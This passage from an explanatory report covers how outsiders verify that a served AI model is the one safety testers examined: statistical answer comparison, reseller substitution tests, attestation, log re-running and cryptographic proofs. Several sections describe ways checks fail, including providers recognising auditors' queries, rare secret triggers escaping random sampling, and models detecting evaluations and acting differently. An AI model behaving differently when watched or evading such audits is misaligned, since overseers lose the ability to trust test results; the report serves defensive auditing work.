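CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the UK institute's budget. In six days at OpenAI, METR used about $400,000 worth of free access to the company's models, which alone would be 4% of CAISI's annual budget. If each specialist cost $250,000 a year in salary and overheads, CAISI's whole budget would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computers.

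AI companies can pay staff far more than the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) can, and CAISI has already lost people. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support. OpenAI has an interest in dealing with one competent federal tester instead of several states with different rules, but CAISI may still need a larger budget.

Experienced staff are especially valuable because a test designed for last year's models may be too easy for this year's. In 2024, the UK institute described tight deadlines before release as a key challenge, and it recommended retesting whenever a developer gave a model new tools, retrained it for a particular field or made another significant change. Several leading companies each update their models a few times a year, so even a well-funded institute would have to choose which changes were worth a full test, and to do so it would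 need developers to tell it what they had changed.

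## AI models served over the internet: is the deployed model the one that was tested?

Customers and government testers usually learn that a model has changed only if the developer tells them. A laboratory can buy a heater and open it up, and a chemist can analyse the gel in an implant, but someone who uses an AI model over the internet sees only the questions they send to the company's computers and the answers that come back.

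### What sits between the tested model and the user

Even an honest company rarely serves exactly what the testers examined. Several things can differ:

- The weights, if the developer has retrained the model and kept the name.
- The precision. Storing each weight in 8 or 4 bits instead of 16, known as *quantization*, makes a model cheaper to run and slightly changes its answers.
- The system instructions, hidden text that the company places before the user's question.
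- Filters that block some questions or answers.
- Routing, which sends some requests to another model, perhaps a cheaper one at busy times.
- Tools, such as web search or the ability to run code.

A company can change most parts of a deployed AI system overnight without telling anyone. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that an accurate audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks. It recommends listing the conditions each finding depends on and having the finding lapse automatically when any of them no longer holds. A finding about a model's biology advice might lapse when the developer retrains the model or removes a filter, but not when it rewords the greeting in the system instructions.

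Some differences between the tested and deployed models are deliberate and harmless. CAISI often tests models with reduced safeguards, so the public version should be safer than the one it tested. Other differences mislead people, as when Meta advertised a leaderboard rank for a version of Llama 4 that nobody could download. An outsider has to find out what has changed before judging whether it matters.

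### Comparing two sets of answers

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) reports the first large check of what companies were actually serving. The researchers chose Meta's Llama models, which many companies offer over the internet. Meta publishes the weights, so the researchers could run their own reference copy.

Language models choose words partly at random, so the same model gives different answers to the same prompt, and comparing one answer with another shows very little. The researchers instead collected about 250 answers from the service and 250 from the reference copy. In the main test these continued 25 short passages from Wikipedia. The method then counts the positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same character. If A is the average number of matches between two reference answers, B the average between two of the service's answers, and C the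 average between one of each, the distance between the two models is

A + B − 2C

Suppose A and B are both 100 matches and C is only 90. The distance is 20, whereas for identical models it should be close to zero. To judge whether 20 could be due to chance, the researchers calculate how often two batches from the reference copy alone would be that far apart.

In the summer of 2024, researchers tested 31 services from nine companies, covering four Llama models. Eleven of the 31 gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights, even after the researchers allowed for two commonly accepted levels of precision. Perplexity's services failed every test. On the Wikipedia prompts, the answers from one of them were about as far from the reference as those from GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different company's model. Only two of the nine companies disclosed making changes that would alter the answers.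 Each audit cost less than $1.

A failed test shows that the answers differ, but it doesn't prove fraud. A company might have compressed the model to save money or set the randomness incorrectly. The count of 11 may also be too low, because in simulations the test typically caught compression and similar changes only 77% of the time. Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the nine companies, and all of its services passed. The researchers disclosed the connection in the paper and published their code and data, so others can check the result.

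The method needs a trusted reference copy of the model. Outsiders can't run the weights of a closed model such as Claude or GPT themselves, so they can only compare its current answers with its earlier ones. That comparison can show that something has changed, but not whether the deployed model matched the tested one to begin with.

### Small changes, mixed traffic and resellers

Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, examined how well these checks work when a company tries to save money without being caught. They trained programs to distinguish a full-precision model's text from that of its compressed version, but the programs did no better than chance. Ordinary benchmarks hardly helped, since Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% on a general knowledge test and its 8-bit version scored 77.8%.

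They also tried the statistical comparison on a service that mixes answers from the real model and a compressed version of it. When 20% of the answers came from the compressed version, the test flagged the service about 5% of the time, the same rate at which it would flag an honest service. The compressed version was a close copy of the real model, and a quite different model would be easier to detect.

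Cai and colleagues sent 100 questions to commercial services and to their own copies of the same models, with every model set to pick the most likely word each time. Even with the randomness turned off, the answers never matched exactly. They had more success with *log probabilities*, which show the probability the model gave each word, but many companies reveal only some of these and some reveal none.

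Research in 2026 has concentrated on resellers, which buy access to a developer's model and sell it on. A reseller can charge for an expensive model and quietly use a cheap one. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) found that one reseller's "GPT-5" gave answers to mathematics and science questions that were statistically distinct from the official model's. Several groups have since built cheaper or more sensitive tests:

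- *KBF* (2026) uses the limits of each model's knowledge as a fingerprint. It caught all 155 substitutions in a trial across 16 services and raised no false alarms.
- Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, ask a service for random numbers or strings, and estimate what fraction of requests goes to a substitute.
- *API-TAIL* (2026) allows for the many legitimate ways of running a model. An audit of 200 requests costs less than $0.16 in fees.
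- *AgentProv* (2026) compares which tools an agent chooses to use, because tests based on its text can falsely accuse an honest company.

False accusations matter because an accused reseller could lose its customers. KBF raised no false alarms in 16 honest comparisons, but by the bound used for automated vehicles, its false-alarm rate could still be as high as 17%.

These tests are useful to someone buying from a reseller, but most use the developer's official service as the reference, so they cannot show whether that service still runs the model that METR or CAISI tested.

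### How many queries an auditor needs

Suppose a company serves a substitute on a share *s* of requests, chosen at random. An auditor who sends *n* random queries will meet the substitute at least once with probability

1 − (1 − s)^n

If s is 5%, an auditor who sends 60 queries has a 95% chance of encountering it at least once. If s is 1%, the auditor needs about 300 queries for the same chance, by the same arithmetic as for automated vehicles.

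An auditor needs far more queries to detect a substitute model than to receive an answer from one. Suppose the auditor's software flags 2% of the genuine model's answers as odd and 30% of the substitute's. If the substitute answers 5% of queries, the proportion flagged rises from 2% to 3.4%. In 60 queries, that is an increase from about one flagged answer to two, which could easily happen by chance. In 2,000 queries, it is an increase from 40 to 68, which would hardly ever happen by chance. If the company halved the substitute's share to 2.5%, the auditor would need about four times as many queries for equally strong evidence, because the increase in the proportion flagged would halve, while random variation in that proportion shrinks only with the square root of the number of queries.

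These calculations also assume that the company treats the auditor like any other customer. If it can recognise 95% of the auditor's queries and always answers those with the genuine model, a substitute that answers 5% of other customers' queries would answer only 0.25% of the auditor's. Sixty queries would then have a 14% chance of reaching the substitute at least once. If the company recognises all the auditor's queries, none will reach the substitute, however many the auditor sends. Cai and colleagues describe this as a particular weakness of tests that use published benchmarks or ask a model its name, because a company can easily recognise the questions, just as Volkswagen's software recognised the official emissions test.

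An auditor can reduce the problem by using ordinary customer accounts and questions that resemble everyday traffic, much as NHTSA buys its test cars from dealers. A stronger defence is to choose the sample after the company has answered. The surprise backchecks in Gujarat worked similarly.

Random queries are also likely to miss dangerous behaviour that needs a rare trigger. If one conversation in a million contains the trigger, 10,000 random queries have a 1% chance of including it. If the trigger is a secret phrase that nobody would type by accident, the chance is practically zero. The tested and deployed models can be identical and both have the trigger, so comparing them would not reveal the problem.

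### Models that recognise a test

A model that can detect when it is being evaluated might behave well for the evaluator and differently for everyone else, even if the company is honest.

Researchers have good evidence that models can often tell whether they are being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) asked nine frontier models to sort 1,000 records into tests and real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, they scored up to 0.83 overall and up to 0.95 on records of agents at work. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) looked inside six models and found that all of them represented test prompts and deployment prompts differently. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, argues that "evaluation awareness" covers several distinct abilities and that safety claims should specify which one the researchers measured.

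It is less clear whether models act on this recognition. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study by Sheshadri and colleagues in which only five of 25 models complied with requests noticeably more often in one setting than in the other. It also cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that a model's stated suspicion that it was being tested had little effect on its behaviour. These findings are reassuring about typical behaviour, but they are weaker evidence about a model that behaves differently only when the stakes are high, because such cases would barely change an average.

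Testers can at least measure how artificial their tests seem to the model. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) compares the UK institute's tests with records of its own staff using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, for ordinary work. If the model mentions being tested much more often in the tests than in the ordinary work, the tests are probably unconvincing. Some suspicion may be unavoidable, because many of the risks arise in high-stakes tasks that nobody yet gives to AI models. A well-informed model could reasonably conclude that such a task was a test.

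*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) makes a similar comparison with the developer's customer traffic. The model, Beam, mentioned being tested about as often in its safety tests as in real use, except in a test of attempts to get round its safeguards. The developer cautions that a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. Apollo Research's count of how often GPT-5.5 recognised a test may therefore be too low.

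Checking that the deployed model is the tested one does not show whether it behaves differently when tested. Volkswagen's cars ran the same software on the test rollers and on the road, but their emissions differed. The most direct evidence would come from how the model behaves in real use, and an outsider needs the developer's records to see that.

### Fingerprints and secure hardware

Outsiders can learn more if the company cooperates. The table compares four methods of establishing which model is running.

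| Method | What it shows | What outsiders must still trust | Use in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash of the weights | Whether two files are identical | That the company runs the file it hashed | Routine for downloaded files |
| Attestation by secure hardware | Which program and weights a protected machine loaded | The chip maker, and the software in and around the machine | Sold by a few small providers, and in testing at OpenAI |
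| Re-computing logged answers | Whether a sample of answers fits the claimed model | That the log is complete and true | Open-source tools, mainly for open-weight models |
| Cryptographic proof | That particular weights produced an answer | The proof system and its software | Open-source prototypes |

A *hash* is a short string calculated from a file, and changing even one weight in a model's file produces a completely different string. An auditor can publish the hash of the model it tested without revealing the weights. But a company could hash the tested file and serve another, so there also has to be evidence that the running program uses the file with that hash.

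*Attestation* makes that connection with a chip that has a protected area, which the owner of the computer cannot read or alter. The chip holds a secret key and uses it to sign a statement of what the protected area has loaded. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a safety test around this idea:

1. The auditor and a regulator agree on the test program and questions.
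2. A protected machine starts up from published software and creates an encryption key. The chip signs a statement identifying both.
3. The developer and the auditor check the statement. The developer then encrypts the model, and the auditor encrypts the questions, so that only that machine can read them.
4. The machine runs the test and publishes the score, with a signed statement that ties it to the hashes of the model, the program and the questions.
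5. When a customer later sends a prompt, a protected machine loads the model only if its hash matches. It returns the answer with another signed statement.

The system hides the auditor's questions from the developer and the model's weights from the auditor. ARC Prize and Epoch AI could use such a system to keep their questions secret from the companies whose models they test.

The prototype was slow and expensive. Running a small Llama model on it cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, about 48 times the $0.12 it cost on an ordinary graphics chip, mostly because the protected machine had no graphics chip. When Cai and colleagues ran a similar model on a newer Nvidia chip with built-in protection, the protection reduced the number of tokens processed per second by less than 3% under heavy use. Cost should therefore not be the main obstacle, at least for models small enough to fit on one chip.

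The prototype also had to compress its model to 4 bits, and the compressed model scored 51.4% on a knowledge test, against 58.9% for the uncompressed version. Schnabl and colleagues' design lets a developer test a compressed copy and serve the full model, with signed evidence that the copy was made from the full model. That evidence doesn't show that the two behave alike, so a safety result for the compressed copy might not hold for the full model.

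Outsiders must also trust the hardware. Nvidia's description of its protected mode excludes "sophisticated physical attacks", according to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, and the AI company usually has physical control of the machines. Two incidents in November 2026 suggest that the surrounding software is a more immediate weakness. Miller (2026) reports in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* that attackers got into Phala, which sells only protected services, through a monitoring system outside the protected area. The server they reached was running in a developer mode that bypassed the protection. At NEAR AI, an attacker used a flaw in the program that serves the models to run malicious code inside the protected area. Volunteer reviewers had pointed out in August that some of its controls had no password.

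NEAR AI's attestation could correctly identify the software, but the software was vulnerable. An attestation is only as useful as the review of the code it identifies, and Miller knows of only one professional audit of the software behind these services.

Protected services are still a tiny part of the market. Miller estimates that they carry 0.5% or less of the traffic through OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. Cohere, a Canadian AI company, added similar protection to a business product in September and plans to publish the software so that auditors can examine it (Kerner, 2026, *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*). These products are meant mainly to assure customers that nobody else can read their prompts. To use them for safety, a company would also have to publish which tests the attested model had passed.

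### Re-running answers from the log

An auditor with a trusted copy of the model can check whether that copy would have produced an answer the company has already given. This is difficult mainly because computers round numbers at every step, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c), and a busy server may add numbers in a different order from a quiet one. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which the same prompt, run 1,000 times with the randomness turned off, produced 80 different answers.

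The method allows for these small differences. The company records the *seed*, a number that fixes the model's random choices. The auditor feeds the prompt and the finished answer into the trusted copy and calculates which token the copy would have chosen at each position with that seed. If the company is honest, more than 98% of the tokens match, and a mismatch usually involves only two or three plausible alternatives. The method detected a model secretly compressed to 4 bits almost every time within 300 tokens. Subtler changes were harder to detect if the auditor and the company used different chips.

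Checking an answer takes less computing than writing it, because the copy can process all the tokens at once instead of one after another. Re-running a random 1% of answers would add at most about 1% to the company's computing.

The sampling formula is much more useful for checking logged answers than for an auditor who sends in questions, because the company has already answered and cannot treat the sampled requests differently. Re-running 300 logged answers would probably expose a substitute model used for 1% of requests.

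A dishonest company could instead falsify the log by answering customers with a cheap model and later running the genuine one on the sampled requests and recording those answers. To prevent this, the company could publish a hash of each answer when sending it, and customers could check the hash against the answer they received. Only a few customers would need to check, provided the company did not know which ones.

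The method also detects accidental faults. In 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a fault in its service had gone unnoticed for weeks and had made its models occasionally produce Thai or Chinese characters in answers to English questions. Karvonen and colleagues simulated similar faults, and the method detected them.

Engineers are also removing the rounding differences. *EigenAI* (2026) reports that results matched exactly in all 10,000 runs on two machines with identical chips, though a different type of chip gave slightly different numbers. According to *LLM-42* (2026), two popular programs for serving models, vLLM and SGLang, now offer a mode that gives repeatable results. An auditor with the same chips and software as the provider could then require an exact match.

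For a closed model, the auditor would need access to the weights and to customers' conversations. The company is unlikely to send out either, so the auditor would probably have to work on the company's premises, under terms like those METR negotiated with OpenAI.

### Proofs that need no trusted copy

A company can use cryptographic proofs instead of showing the auditor its weights. It first publishes a *commitment*, which fixes the weights as a hash does. With each answer, it then produces a proof, a file that would be practically impossible to create unless those weights had produced the answer. Anyone can check the file without a secure chip or a copy of the model.

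Until recently, such proofs were too slow for large models. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, which the company released as open source. Anthropic suggests that proofs could reveal when a routing service substitutes a cheaper model, and could help verify that companies are keeping to limits on the pace of AI development. In *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, Pogorelec (2026) reports an overhead of 70 to 95 times. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), published the same month, describes a rival system and compares it with FlashProve.

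| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Largest model proved | Llama 4 Maverick, about 400 billion parameters | Qwen models of about 32 billion |
| Overhead | 70 to 95 times | 41 to 50 times |
| Size of a proof | About 19 MB | About 141 MB for 4,096 tokens |
| Keeps the weights secret? | Yes | No |
| Checks the model's random choices? | No | Yes |

Sable takes about a minute and a half to prove 4,096 tokens on one graphics chip, and this costs 6.4 cents. But each proof reveals a little about the weights, and about 19,000 proofs would reveal them completely, so Solberg recommends Sable for auditing open-weight models. FlashProve hides the weights, but only for a limited number of batches, and by default it proves only one token of an answer. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) describes a design for commercial services that has no batch limit.

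A company could save money by proving only a random sample of its answers, chosen after it had sent them. At these overheads, proving 1% of its answers would add roughly 40% to 95% to its computing, while re-running the same answers would add at most 1%. That is a lot of extra computing to keep the weights away from an auditor. Proofs make more sense for a few important answers, or between parties that would never let each other into their data centres.

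*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) proposes a faster method, in which the company commits to the whole calculation but reveals only sampled parts of it. An older system took 388 seconds to prove one run of a small Llama model, while the new one makes its commitment in about six thousandths of a second. Because the new method checks only a sample, it offers a chance, rather than near certainty, of catching a substitution.

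Proofs work with whole numbers, so FlashProve and Sable also both require replacing the original model with a version that does all its arithmetic in whole numbers. Sable's version of a Qwen model gave the same most likely token as the original 86% of the time. The proof applies only to the whole-number version, so a developer would have to serve that version to customers and run its safety tests on it too. Filters, search tools and the router that picks a model are separate programs, and a company could change any of them without invalidating the proofs.
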